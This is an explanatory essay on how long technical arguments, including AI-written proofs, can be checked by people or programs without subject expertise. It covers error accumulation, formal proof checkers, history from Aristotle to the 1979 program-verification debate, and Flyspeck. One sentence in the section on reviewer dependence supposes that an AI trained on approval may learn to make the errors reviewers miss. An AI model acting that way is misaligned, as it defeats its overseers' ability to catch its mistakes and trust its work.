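# Checking long technical arguments by AI systems without subject expertise

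## What would it take to check a long technical argument without knowing its subject?

A technical argument is a proof, scientific analysis or engineering calculation that gives people reason to believe something they cannot observe directly. Specialists have traditionally checked these arguments, as when one mathematician referees another's proof or one engineer checks another's calculations. AI systems now write such arguments faster than specialists can read them, and some are too long for anyone to read. This has created interest in checkers, human or automated, that know nothing about the subject.

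By late 2026, checking long technical arguments without knowing their subject had become a practical problem. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematicians' blog Xena, reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October and that a sign error has since forced the retraction of three. A month later, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, appeared in 17 million lines of code that no human could check. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, warns that AI can produce plausible but unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, and that reviewers are under growing pressure. Elsewhere, reviewers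 often lack the material they need for a check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with public code but only 38% with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### Arguments, validity and soundness

An argument is a chain of inference steps from premises to a conclusion, offered as grounds for believing the conclusion. The premises are its starting points, such as measurements, definitions or theorems already proved. Each step derives a new statement from the premises or from statements derived earlier.

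Although a long technical argument is written in sequence, its steps form a network, because later steps depend on earlier ones and a single intermediate result may support dozens of others. Mathematicians who translate large proofs into computer-checkable form often draw this network before they start. They call the drawing a blueprint, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a map of every formalised statement and of how the statements depend on one another. In the project to formalise the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become less common among larger numbers, software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend could volunteer to prove one statement on the map. Someone working on one statement needs the statements directly connected to it and can ignore most of the rest.

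An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The argument "All metals are solid at room temperature; mercury is a metal; therefore mercury is solid at room temperature" is valid, but its first premise and its conclusion are false. Replacing "solid at room temperature" with "able to conduct electricity" throughout makes the argument sound. The argument "Some metals are magnetic; iron is a metal; therefore iron is magnetic" is invalid even though every sentence in it is true, because the same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that copper is magnetic.

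A person who had never heard of mercury could still see that the argument about it is valid, because its pattern (all A are B; m is an A; so m is B) holds whatever the letters stand for. This is the only reason to hope that a checker could manage without knowing the subject. But that person could not learn from the pattern that mercury is a liquid, so the hope is limited.

A domain-independent checker is a person or procedure that judges an argument without knowledge particular to its subject. The checker may use logic and arithmetic, but not metallurgy, for example. To certify a conclusion is to give sufficient grounds for relying on it for a stated purpose and under stated assumptions. The purpose matters because grounds that suffice for choosing between two bridge designs may not suffice for opening the bridge to traffic. Stating the assumptions allows a checker to certify that a foundation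 will hold if the soil survey is right, without judging the soil itself.

### What a full check has to cover

Suppose an AI system produces a 200-page argument that an old road bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries. Anyone who wants to rely on it has four things to establish:

1. Each step follows from the statements it rests on.
2. The premises are true.
3. The formal or technical statement means what the reader takes it to mean.
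4. The argument leaves out nothing relevant.

Checking the steps of a bridge report seems to take less knowledge of bridges than checking its other parts, but it still takes some when steps are skipped or aren't deductive. Where the report multiplies a stress by an area, anyone can repeat the multiplication. But "By the usual fatigue analysis, the joints are adequate" is written as a single step, and only a specialist can supply the twenty steps it skips. Ordinary technical prose almost never includes such steps, and until someone writes them out, a reader needs to know the subject to check the argument. Many scientific steps are also not deductive. A trial on 400 patients supports a conclusion about patients in general without strictly implying it, and judging how strong that support is usually takes some knowledge of the field.

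Checking an argument's premises takes more than logic. Somebody has to measure how strong the steel is and inspect the rivets, and somebody has to know which measurements to trust. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny focused on how the system had identified what it made. In pure mathematics the premises are axioms and established theorems, so there is hardly any need for this kind of checking. Mathematics is therefore the easiest field for a checker with no expertise, and success there may not carry over to other fields.

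A statement can be correctly written and still not mean what was intended. "Can carry a 40-tonne lorry" might mean once, or several hundred times a day for fifty years. Xena gives a mathematical example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that if n is 3 or more, no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A short piece of code in Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics, appears to state this for all "natural numbers". But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Lean still accepts it as well formed. Someone would eventually notice this error, because a false statement can't be proved. An error that turns a hard theorem into an easy one is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Catching either error takes a reader who knows both the theorem and Lean.

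Omissions are the hardest flaws to catch by reading, because a checker has to know what should be on the page to notice that it is missing. The bridge report, for example, may never mention corrosion. How much harm an omission does depends on the kind of argument. In a valid deduction, the conclusion still follows from the premises when someone adds more facts, although those facts may reveal a separate problem, that a premise was false. But further facts can weaken an argument from evidence. One striking experiment is less convincing once the reader learns that the researchers ran forty and reported one. Ding and colleagues list selecting a result afterwards from many attempts among the reasons why an AI-written paper may contain no discovery.

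So a checker who knows nothing about bridges seems able to check fully written-out steps but little else. The other tasks need expertise, but specialists don't always have to supply it anew for each argument. They can vet a definition once, and everyone can then reuse it. This happened with the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, which number theorists had vetted, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

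### Why length matters

Checking one step of an argument may be easy, but checking many steps without missing an error is harder because small chances of error accumulate. If each step is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, then all n steps are right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nε) for small ε. With 1,000 steps and a 0.999 chance that each is right, the chance that all of them are right is about 0.37. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 are right, one needs an error rate of about 5 in 100,000 per step.

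| Number of steps | Chance that all are right, at 1 error per 1,000 steps | Error rate per step that gives a 95% chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 5 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 5 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 5 in 1,000,000 |

Arguments this long are no longer rare. In September 2026, AI agents built by Anthropic produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem whose final version used 29,500 intermediate theorems, The Next Web reported. If each theorem had had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of error, the chance of an error-free proof would have been less than one in a trillion.

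In *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, Viteri and DeDeo (2020) trace the worry that errors accumulate over a long argument to David Hume. They note that at one error per 1,000 steps, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely than not to have failed, so mathematical knowledge should be less certain than everyday belief. Hardly anyone accepts this, which suggests that the calculation leaves something out.

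The weak point of the 0.37 figure is its assumption that errors are independent. If errors always occurred together, so that an argument was either right or wrong at every step, the same error rate of 1 in 1,000 would leave the whole argument right 99.9% of the time. If no two errors ever occurred in the same argument, every argument of 1,000 steps would contain exactly one. The 0.37 figure lies between these extremes, and the error rate per step isn't enough to determine where a real argument falls.

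Dependence matters just as much among reviewers. A reviewer who catches nine errors in ten cuts the error rate from 1 in 1,000 steps to 1 in 10,000, which raises the 1,000-step argument's chance of being free of errors from 0.37 to about 0.90. A second reviewer would raise it to 0.99, but only by catching nine in ten of the errors the first one missed. Two copies of one AI model may well miss the same errors. An AI system whose training rewarded approval may also have learned to make the mistakes that reviewers overlook, so the errors that remain in its output may not be random.

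The arithmetic also assumes that one wrong step breaks the whole argument, but there is often a second route to a claim. At 1 error per 1,000 steps, a single line of 100 steps fails about 9.5% of the time, while two independent lines of 50 steps, either of which would be enough, both fail about 0.24% of the time. Viteri and DeDeo add that proofs come in modules, tightly linked groups of claims that a reader can come to trust without first settling everything else. They also note that a conclusion can support its premises, as when an obviously correct result increases confidence in the principles behind it.

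Viteri and DeDeo built these features into a model of how belief spreads through a network of claims, and ran it on 48 proofs written with Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. Most of the networks had more than 10,000 nodes. At an error rate of 1 in 100 per step, a chain of that length would almost certainly contain an error, yet the average belief in the final theorem stayed above 0.93 in every case. This explains why mathematicians feel sure of their proofs, but it is less clear whether it justifies their confidence. Viteri and DeDeo say that their model describes fallible reasoning and fits false beliefs as well as true ones. Spinoza's *Ethics*, a seventeenth-century work of metaphysics set out in axioms and propositions, scored 0.906. Also, a step in a strict deduction usually needs all of the statements beneath it, so an extra link adds a possible point of failure rather than a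 backup. Viteri and DeDeo found that a few claims in each network have hundreds of times the average influence, and an error in one of those would spread widely.

Mathematicians seem to do better than the chain calculation predicts. In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2019) argues that mathematical practice has ways of reliably meeting the formal standard even though long formal derivations are fragile. Many errors are also repairable, since a faulty step does not make the conclusion false and another mathematician can often find a way round it. But these practices depend on knowing the subject, so a checker who does not know it can rely on very little of this and has to get the steps right.

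### When checking is easier than finding

Checking an argument without knowing its subject may be possible because some answers are much easier to check than to find. Someone may need several minutes to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but can confirm that 83 and 97 work with one multiplication. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but a checker only has to confirm that the solution keeps the printed digits and that every row, column and box holds the digits 1 to 9. Neither check requires skill at the original problem or trust in whoever solved it.

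Only some problems have this property. In general, there is no short way to show that a particular chess move is the best available, and a checker may have to explore nearly as many continuations as the player did. A checker also cannot confirm that a drug is safe over twenty years by rereading the argument for it, however carefully. But a wrong answer may have a short refutation even where a correct one has no short confirmation. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call a field "witness-admitting" if incorrect answers in it come with something that proves the error and that a checker can verify from a small excerpt, such as a counterexample, a failing test case or a slip in the algebra. Mathematics and programming mostly qualify, but matters of taste do not. Researchers disagree about the extent to which judging is easier than producing in general.

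### Three kinds of checker

A formal checker is a computer program that accepts an argument only if every step follows one of a fixed list of rules. The argument has to be a formal proof, written in an exact language using software called a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq. In *Formally Verified Mathematics*, Avigad and Harrison (2014) credit the precise language and clear rules of mathematics for making this possible. Of all the candidates, a formal checker comes closest to working independently of the subject, because it applies the same rules to a theorem about prime numbers and to one about bridges. Length is also less of a problem, because the program is no less reliable at step 900,000 than at step 1. Its errors are clustered, since a bug in a rule threatens every proof that uses the rule, while a correct rule stays correct. But the program checks only the steps, and cannot determine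 whether the statement is the intended one or whether the assumptions are true of any actual bridge.

An AI reviewer is a language model used to judge an argument or locate its errors. It reads ordinary prose, so nobody has to translate the argument into a formal language, and it can comment on doubtful premises and suspicious omissions. It can do this because its training included a great deal of text about the subject, which gives it knowledge that the person relying on it lacks. Its approval doesn't guarantee that the argument is correct. Ding and colleagues rank sound formal verifiers as the strongest checks, with executable tests and physical experiments below them, and put a model's opinion in the bottom band with human judgment. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that most research has tested whether a judge reaches the right verdict on a solution, and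 seldom whether the judge found the actual mistake. The difference matters because a reviewer that rejects a bad argument for a bad reason may misjudge the next one.

The remaining candidate is a human judge who examines only parts of the argument. Marro and colleagues contrast confirming that an entire 50-page proof is valid, which may be out of reach, with deciding whether one disputed step follows from the step before it. In their scheme, AI critics look for errors, other models vote on each alleged error, and people rule on the narrow disputes where the vote is not unanimous. If the judge correctly upholds an allegation, the answer is wrong, but if no allegation succeeds, we know only that these particular critics failed to establish an error with the time and ability they had.

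## What did the historical debate over formal logic and experiment establish?

Aristotle set out the first system of formal logic, a way of judging arguments by their form, in the fourth century BC. Philosophers have argued ever since over how well arguments can be judged this way without help from people who know the subject. Most of the positions in the present dispute over AI-written proofs already had defenders by 1979.

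### Where premises come from

Aristotle begins *Posterior Analytics* by observing that anyone who learns by argument must already know something. The learner may first have to accept a fact, understand what a word means, or both. A student who doesn't know what "triangle" means, for example, learns nothing from a theorem about triangles.

Aristotle's logic consists of syllogisms, arguments in which two premises with a term in common yield a conclusion. The argument about mercury and metals is one. For science, however, he wanted a demonstration, which he defined as a syllogism that gives scientific knowledge to anyone who grasps it. A syllogism can be valid and have true premises without being a demonstration.

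Aristotle illustrates the difference with two arguments about the planets. In the first, things that do not twinkle are near, and the planets do not twinkle, so the planets are near. This argument is valid, and he took its premises to be true, but it proves only the fact that the planets are near, since not twinkling does not explain why they are near. In the second, things that are near do not twinkle, and the planets are near, so the planets do not twinkle. This argument also explains its conclusion, since the planets do not twinkle because they are near. Both arguments have the same pattern, so someone who checks only the pattern will pass both without learning which one explains its conclusion.

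If every premise of a demonstration needed its own demonstration, the chain of proofs would never end. If the chain looped back, the same statement would have to come both before and after another, which Aristotle rejects as impossible. So some premises must come from outside demonstration, and his account of them begins with perception. Animals perceive particular things, and some animals remember them. In humans, many memories of the same thing form experience, from which the mind picks out what the cases share. He compares this to a fleeing army that re-forms when one soldier makes a stand and then another joins him. People then grasp the first principles through a state he calls intuition.

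Intuition is the weak part of Aristotle's account. He argues by elimination that intuition must grasp first principles, because they must be better known than anything proved from them and only intuition is more accurate than science. He adds that intuition is always true. But people have felt just as sure of principles that turned out to be false, such as the principle that nature allows no empty space, and Aristotle gives no test an outsider could use to tell insight from strong conviction. His argument about the chain of proofs has lasted better. No proof can establish all of its own premises, however carefully someone checks it, and on his account the people who can supply the missing ones are those with long experience of the subject.

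Francis Bacon, an English lawyer and statesman, thought the trouble began earlier, with the words. *Novum Organum* (1620) grants that a syllogism compels people to agree but denies that it establishes anything about the things themselves. The next aphorism argues that syllogisms consist of propositions, propositions consist of words, and words stand for notions, so if people formed the notions hastily, nothing they build on them is firm. His example is the word "humid". Depending on which of its loose senses one picks, flame is humid, air is not humid, or glass is humid.

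The example combines two faults, an ambiguous word and a bad category. If a word changes its sense between premises, the argument is invalid, and a checker can catch the error by insisting on a fixed definition. But a word with one fixed sense may still mark out a bad category. Suppose a physician has seen quinine cure malaria and concludes that quinine cures fevers. Since typhoid is a fever, the physician infers that quinine cures typhoid. The syllogism is valid, and strictly defining "fever" as a raised body temperature doesn't help, because the mistake was to treat all fevers as one kind of thing. Only someone who knows about fevers is likely to spot that mistake.

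In two earlier aphorisms, Bacon says that the logic of his day helped nobody find new sciences and did more harm than good because it stabilized errors that people already shared. This goes too far, because deduction can help expose a bad notion. The quinine syllogism yields a prediction about typhoid patients, and a physician who tests it will soon find that something is wrong. Bacon was also closer to Aristotle than he sounds, since both traced first principles to induction from particular cases and differed mainly over how slowly and carefully to proceed.

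Bacon hoped that his method of induction would make differences in intellect matter little, as a ruler lets anyone draw a straight line. To find the nature of heat, he listed cases in which heat is present, such as sunlight, similar cases in which it is absent, such as moonlight, and cases in which it varies. But he had to judge that moonlight was similar enough to sunlight to be worth listing, so even the first step of the method required knowledge of the subject.

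### Leibniz's plan to calculate

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) wanted to repair both the notions and the logic. According to Li's *Operatio per characteres* (2023), he pursued a universal language throughout his life. He planned to break complex concepts into simple ones, list these in a catalogue of elementary thoughts, and give each a sign, so that people could reason by working with the signs.

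In drafts from 1679, Leibniz used numbers as the signs. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", defined as "rational animal", is 2 × 3 = 6. "Every human is an animal" is true because 2 divides 6. Arithmetic can also show that an argument is valid. If every A is B and every B is C, then B's number divides A's and C's number divides B's, so C's number must divide A's, which means that every A is C. A person who does not know what the letters or numbers stand for can make this check. Single numbers could not express that no human is a stone, so Leibniz then gave each concept a pair of numbers, one marked plus and one marked minus. Two concepts were incompatible if the plus number of one shared a factor with the minus number of the other.

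Leibniz expected this to make every fallacy "nothing but an error of calculation", in Robert Latta's 1898 translation. Two philosophers who disagreed would have no more need to argue than two accountants. They could sit down, with a friend if they liked, and calculate. Couturat's *The Logic of Leibniz* (English translation, 2012) quotes his hope of calculating "in every sort of matter", not only in mathematics. *Historia y elogio de la lengua o característica universal*, a Spanish version of a text from 1680, gives his reason: some things have no weight and others have no parts to measure, but everything that exists admits of number. He had already applied the geometrical style to politics. In 1669 he published a proof, in numbered propositions, that the Polish nobles should elect the Count Palatine of Neuburg as their king, but they elected someone else.

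Leibniz claimed less for calculation on questions of fact than his slogan suggests. He separated truths of reason, which people can prove by a finite analysis of concepts, from truths of fact, such as Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon. He thought the analysis of a truth of fact would never end, so only God could grasp it in full and people have to rely on experience. Where the evidence was incomplete, he wanted a calculation to show which conclusion was most probable. Two people who disagree about a murder could then calculate how strongly the testimony implicates the accused, but they would first need a figure for how often such witnesses tell the truth, which they could not get by analysing concepts.

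Leibniz, in *The True Method*, a short text probably from 1677, holds that knowledge depends on proof and that few people know how to discover proofs. He explains that mathematicians do better than other scholars because they can test a claim with pen and paper, without following or even seeing its proof. One of his examples is casting out nines, an old check on multiplication. The checker adds up the digits of each number, repeating until a single digit is left. For 83 × 97, 83 gives 2 and 97 gives 7, and their product, 14, gives 5. The correct answer, 8,051, also gives 5. The wrong answer 8,061 gives 6, so the test refutes it. But 8,501, another wrong answer, gives 5, so passing the test doesn't prove an answer right.

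René Descartes raised the main objection to a universal language in 1629. He argued that the true philosophy had to come first, because somebody would have to know what the simple concepts are. Leibniz later replied that the language could grow along with knowledge and did not have to wait for a finished philosophy. In mathematics he was right. Gottlob Frege published an exact language for logic in 1879, long before anyone had settled the foundations of mathematics, and the languages of modern proof assistants descend from work he began. Nobody has produced a comparable catalogue of simple concepts for medicine or bridge engineering.

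Even in logic, people cannot always settle a dispute by calculating. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of basic logic (first-order logic), whether it is valid. Their result does not affect the checking of a formal proof already written out. So the part of Leibniz's plan that works in general is checking a finished calculation, as an accountant would, and somebody still has to produce that calculation.

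### The air pump

Leibniz took the idea that reasoning is a kind of computation partly from Thomas Hobbes, the author of *Leviathan*. Hobbes saw geometry as the model of knowledge because its conclusions followed from definitions that people had made themselves. In the 1660s he used this standard to criticize the new experimental science, especially that of Robert Boyle.

In 1659, Boyle's assistant Robert Hooke built him an air pump that drew the air out of a large glass globe. Boyle described 43 experiments with it in *New Experiments Physico-Mechanical* (1660). In the best known, he put a mercury barometer inside the globe. The mercury in a barometer stands about 29 inches high in open air. As the pump drew out the air, the column sank almost to the level of the mercury in the dish below. Boyle concluded that the pressure of the surrounding air had held the mercury up.

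Boyle separated his explanation of why the mercury fell from what he called matters of fact, such as the fall itself. He declined to say whether the globe was truly empty. He thought people could be certain enough of a matter of fact for practical purposes if reliable witnesses had seen it, and he named Christopher Wren and the mathematician John Wallis among the witnesses to the barometer trial. He later compared this use of several witnesses to the practice of courts, where two witnesses can establish a murder but one cannot. He also described his apparatus and his failures at length so that distant readers could picture a trial or repeat it.

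Hobbes replied in 1661 with the *Dialogus Physicus*. He complained that the experimenters met in a private room and chose their own company, so their agreement was not public in the way they pretended. He also objected that the pump leaked. The finest part of the air could slip in past the piston, so the globe might be as full as before. Finally, he argued that experiments, however many, did not amount to philosophy, which had to show how effects follow from causes, and one effect can have many possible causes.

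Hobbes was right that the pump leaked, as Boyle had admitted, and the leaks made results harder to interpret. Boyle had expected two polished marble discs, which stick together in ordinary air, to fall apart inside the globe. They stayed together, and he blamed the remaining air. In the Netherlands, Christiaan Huygens built his own pump and found that water freed of air bubbles stayed up in a tube from which it should have fallen. Boyle suspected Huygens's pump until Huygens came to London in 1663 and produced the same effect there. Wren and Wallis could vouch for the falling mercury by sight, but nobody could see how much air was left in the globe. To judge whether the disc and water trials had worked, a person had to know how a good pump behaves.

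Hobbes, who preferred geometric proof to experiment, published several flawed proofs that he had squared the circle, that is, constructed a square with exactly the area of a given circle. Wallis pointed out the errors, but Hobbes rarely gave way. Their quarrel lasted more than twenty years, even though Hobbes thought geometry was the one subject in which people had no cause to disagree. Boyle answered another critic, the Jesuit Francis Line, with an experiment that needed no pump. He trapped air in the short arm of a J-shaped tube, poured mercury into the long arm, and found that doubling the pressure on the air roughly halved its volume. Anyone with a long glass tube and enough mercury could repeat the experiment, and the apparatus had no piston that might leak.

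Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985) made the dispute between Boyle and Hobbes a standard case in the history of science. They argued that Boyle's matters of fact rested on conventions about who counted as a trustworthy witness and how gentlemen should disagree. These conventions, they argued, were part of a wider settlement of political order after the English Civil War. They concluded that Hobbes was right that knowledge, like the state, is a human product.

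Other scholars have contested this reading. Noel Malcolm argued that the Royal Society kept Hobbes at a distance largely because his reputation for irreligion would have embarrassed it, and that his view of science was closer to its members' views than Shapin and Schaffer suggest. Shapin and Schaffer had stressed how Boyle's methods produced agreement, but Rose-Mary Sargent defended them as a reasoned way of learning from nature, with varied and repeated trials that could expose mistakes. Bruno Latour admired the book but objected that Shapin and Schaffer question every claim about nature while taking "power" and "society" for granted as explanations. A simpler objection is that although people did have to agree on rules for testimony, it doesn't follow that their agreement made the mercury fall.

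### Toulmin and the standards of a field

Boyle borrowed his standard for witnesses from the courtroom. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin took the law as a model for argument in general. He thought logicians were wrong to treat mathematics as the ideal and judge everything else by how far it fell short. A claim rests on data, he said, and a warrant justifies the step from the data to the claim. If someone challenges the warrant, the arguer has to produce its backing. Many warrants have exceptions, which Toulmin called conditions of rebuttal.

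| Element | Toulmin's example | The same element in a bridge report |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Harry was born in Bermuda | Strain readings and traffic counts for the joints |
| Claim | Harry is presumably a British subject | The joints will presumably last fifty years |
| Warrant | A person born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | Joints of this type, under loads this small, generally last that long |
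| Backing | The statutes on nationality | Laboratory fatigue tests on similar joints |
| Rebuttal | Unless both his parents were foreigners, for example | Unless water has corroded the steel, for example |

Toulmin called some features of argument field-invariant, meaning that they are the same in every field. The word "cannot" rules something out in both physics and law, and a claim in either field needs data and a warrant. But the grounds for ruling something out are field-dependent. A physicist may appeal to a law of nature and a lawyer to a statute. The backing for "whales are mammals" is a system of classification, while the backing for a claim about the religion of most Saudi Arabians is statistical. According to Toulmin, writing all of these in the form "All A are B" hides the differences that matter most in judging them.

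A formal logician could reply that a general checker is still possible. If the warrant is written down as a premise, the argument about Harry becomes an ordinary deduction, which someone who doesn't know nationality law can check. Toulmin could answer that this person still doesn't know whether the new premise is true. That is correct, but the person can still check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Nationality law is needed to judge the new premise, and Aristotle had already found that logic can't establish all of its own premises.

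Lewis Carroll pointed out a limit to this reply in 1895. In his dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise, the tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but asks for the rule of inference to be added as a further premise. Achilles adds it, and the tortoise asks for the rule that connects the longer list to the conclusion, and so on forever. At some point a reasoner has to follow a rule without stating it as a premise. Formal systems handle this by fixing a short list of logical rules in advance and requiring everything else, including all the warrants of a particular field, to appear as premises.

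Exceptions are harder to handle than the warrants themselves. A warrant that holds "generally" does not always hold, so one more fact about Harry's parents can undo the conclusion. Logicians have since developed formal systems that allow for exceptions. In the default logic that Raymond Reiter published in 1980, for example, a rule applies unless someone can derive a listed exception. A checker can apply such a rule mechanically, but only a person who knows nationality law, or steel, can judge whether the list is missing an exception.

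Fields also share more warrants than Toulmin's examples suggest. A drug trial and a test of bridge steel may rely on the same statistical warrant, so one group of statisticians can vet it for both. But experts also make some reliable judgments that they can't explain, as when a radiologist sees that a shadow on an X-ray looks wrong. Toulmin's distinction shows that warrants and their exceptions have to come from the field, but it rules out a general checker only where people in the field can't state their warrants for the checker to apply.

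### Proofs that people believe

Toulmin doubted that mathematical proof was a good model for other arguments, and the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) doubted that formal proof was a good model even for mathematics. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* attacked program verification, the attempt to prove that software meets its specification.

De Millo and colleagues began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues in a corridor or at a blackboard. If they find it interesting and plausible, the mathematician writes it up, and referees read it. Later readers put it into their own words, find other proofs, generalise it and use it elsewhere, and each success adds some confidence. Publication comes early in this process. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for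 eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. An American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results in topology and exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then obtained a proof that supported the American result. De Millo and colleagues argued that other mathematicians do correct such errors, without the help of symbolic logic.

Program verifications don't go through this process. De Millo and colleagues imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification made up of shallow algebraic substitutions. They argued that nobody would sketch it on a napkin or be able to borrow an idea from it, so people could not come to believe it gradually and would have to accept it on faith or not at all. They also didn't think anyone could build a large verification out of small ones. In real software, a change to one line can have effects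 anywhere, and they saw no reason to expect a proof of one version to carry over to the next.

A separate objection did not depend on length. What a customer wants is informal and a program is formal, so somebody has to get from one to the other by an informal step. That step can be enormous. The payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates. A programmer who reads the message "VERIFIED" learns that the program matches its specification, and may then drop precautions that would have limited the damage from a failure. De Millo and colleagues found an example in Euclid, a programming language meant for verification. Its designers had made no special provision for handling exceptions, because verified programs should not produce errors when they run. (James Fetzer's later argument about physical machines, and the quarrel over the VIPER microprocessor, concern the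 further gap between a program and its hardware.)

### The replies

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch pioneer of program proofs, had already responded to a conference version from 1977. In *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, he accused the paper of attacking a caricature, in which one line of program needs 66 lines of proof and the resulting proofs are too ugly for anyone to share. He wrote that researchers in the field were eagerly exchanging and criticising their methods of proof. He also argued that a good formal argument was the most concise way to convey understanding, and that mathematicians should look for theorems with short proofs. This is a strong defence of short proofs by people with good taste, but it gives little reassurance to someone with a very long machine-generated proof that no person has shortened.

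That November the journal printed readers' letters as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Pomerantz, Glazer and other readers, 1979). Some readers were delighted. Allan Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, was grateful to learn why he need not look for formal proofs of his programs. Leslie Lamport was not persuaded. He wrote that a theorem either follows from a set of axioms or it doesn't, and that nobody should settle the matter by "a general election". He compared a program with no demonstration of its correctness to a conjecture. De Millo and colleagues had described how mathematicians come to believe a theorem, while Lamport described what makes it correct. The two accounts are compatible, and a checker needs both, because a correct derivation doesn't help someone who has no reason to believe it is correct.

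W. D. Maurer, who worked on verification himself, wrote the longest reply. He pointed out that people trust compilers without reading the machine code they produce, and he hoped people would come to trust verifiers in the same way. He also rejected the claim about small changes. If a program consists of a main part and n subroutines, a verifier has n + 1 proofs to do, and a change to one subroutine leaves most of the other proofs valid. Maurer largely agreed with his opponents about the gap between wishes and specifications. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, he said, but not that the specification is what the users wanted. He expected the bugs in verified programs to come from the specification, as when a computer prints a cheque for $0.00 because nobody specified that it shouldn't.

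Several letters suggested that the second kind was the larger problem. Richard Hill cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 17% of their maintenance time on emergency fixes and routine debugging and 40% on improvements that users had requested. Joshua Turner argued that a machine-readable specification is just another program, with its own errors, so a verifier can only show that two encodings agree. He was right about what a verifier shows, but that agreement can still be useful. The specification of a sorting program need only require that the output be in order and contain the same items as the input. A reader can understand that quickly, whereas a fast sorting program may be pages long. Turner's objection applies much more strongly to the railway payroll, whose specification is about as complicated as the program.

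De Millo and colleagues answered that their critics had confused algorithms with programs. Maurer had described puzzling over an 11-line sorting program until the solution came to him on the motorway. They said he could do this because the program was short and interesting, and that nobody would think as hard about the report-writing code in an accounts package. They also argued that if an imperfect proof was still supposed to raise confidence, somebody should show that proving programs worked as well as ordinary testing. So far, they said, only the verifiers had vouched for it. The demand for evidence was fair in 1979, given that Maurer's own price for proving a two-page cheque-writing program was $10,000.

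Thirty years later, when Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan published *Social processes, program verification and all that* (2009), researchers had verified optimising compilers and parts of operating systems, and had completed formal proofs of major theorems that ran from 30,000 to 75,000 lines. The prediction that nobody would ever verify a useful system had failed. Asperti and colleagues still accept that proof is a social activity. They adopt the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's suggestion that a proof has always served two purposes, to certify that a statement is true and to explain why, and that these can now be separated. A computer can do the certifying while people look for an explanation they can understand.

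But people also need a reason to trust a computer's certificate, and Maurer's comparison suggests one. Hardly anyone reads compiled code, but thousands of people use the same compiler and report its faults. A proof checker can build up a record in the same way, even if nobody has read the proofs it checks. The social process then tests the checker and the definitions that many people share. It does much less to test a specification written for one customer, which may have only a handful of readers, so the 1979 objection still applies to such specifications.

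Lamport later wrote that De Millo and colleagues had made excellent observations but had framed the debate badly, as a choice between sensible engineering without verification and a fantasy believed only by naive enthusiasts. Their account of mathematics was also more favorable than their own figures suggested. They cited an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and added that most are ignored. Even willing readers sometimes give up. Asperti and colleagues report that referees spent three years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and concluded that they believed it but could not check it thoroughly.

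AI systems have made the shortage of readers worse. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of AI agents to work on optimisation theory and physical science, and within weeks had more notes, drafts and formal proofs than they could review in months. They point out that publication has always assumed that authors check their work before anyone else sees it. They found no major scientific error in the part they have checked so far, but they do not yet know how much of the rest is correct.

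## How does a proof assistant check a proof that no human can read?

A proof assistant checks a proof with a small program called the kernel, which applies fixed rules without searching for proofs or following the argument's overall strategy. People who rely on the result need to trust the kernel and know exactly which statement it accepted, but they don't need to trust the author.

### The Kepler conjecture

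In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the one grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify it. An editor told Hales that the referees never would, because they had run out of energy.

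Hales responded in 2003 by starting a project called Flyspeck to write out the whole proof for a computer to check. He estimated it would take twenty years of work. He and 21 co-authors finished in August 2014, mostly with a proof assistant called HOL Light, whose kernel is only about 500 lines long. Checking one group of inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The team found and corrected errors in the original proof, none of them fatal.

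Writing the formal proof required a great deal of knowledge about spheres, even though the kernel of HOL Light contains nothing about them. Supplying the steps that the original text had left out took more than eleven years. AI systems can now do much of that writing.

### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Lean treats a proof as a kind of program. Every expression in Lean has a type, which determines how other expressions can use it. The number 7, for example, has the type "natural number", and a function that doubles numbers has the type "natural number to natural number". If someone gives that function a word instead of a number, Lean reports an error without running the function.

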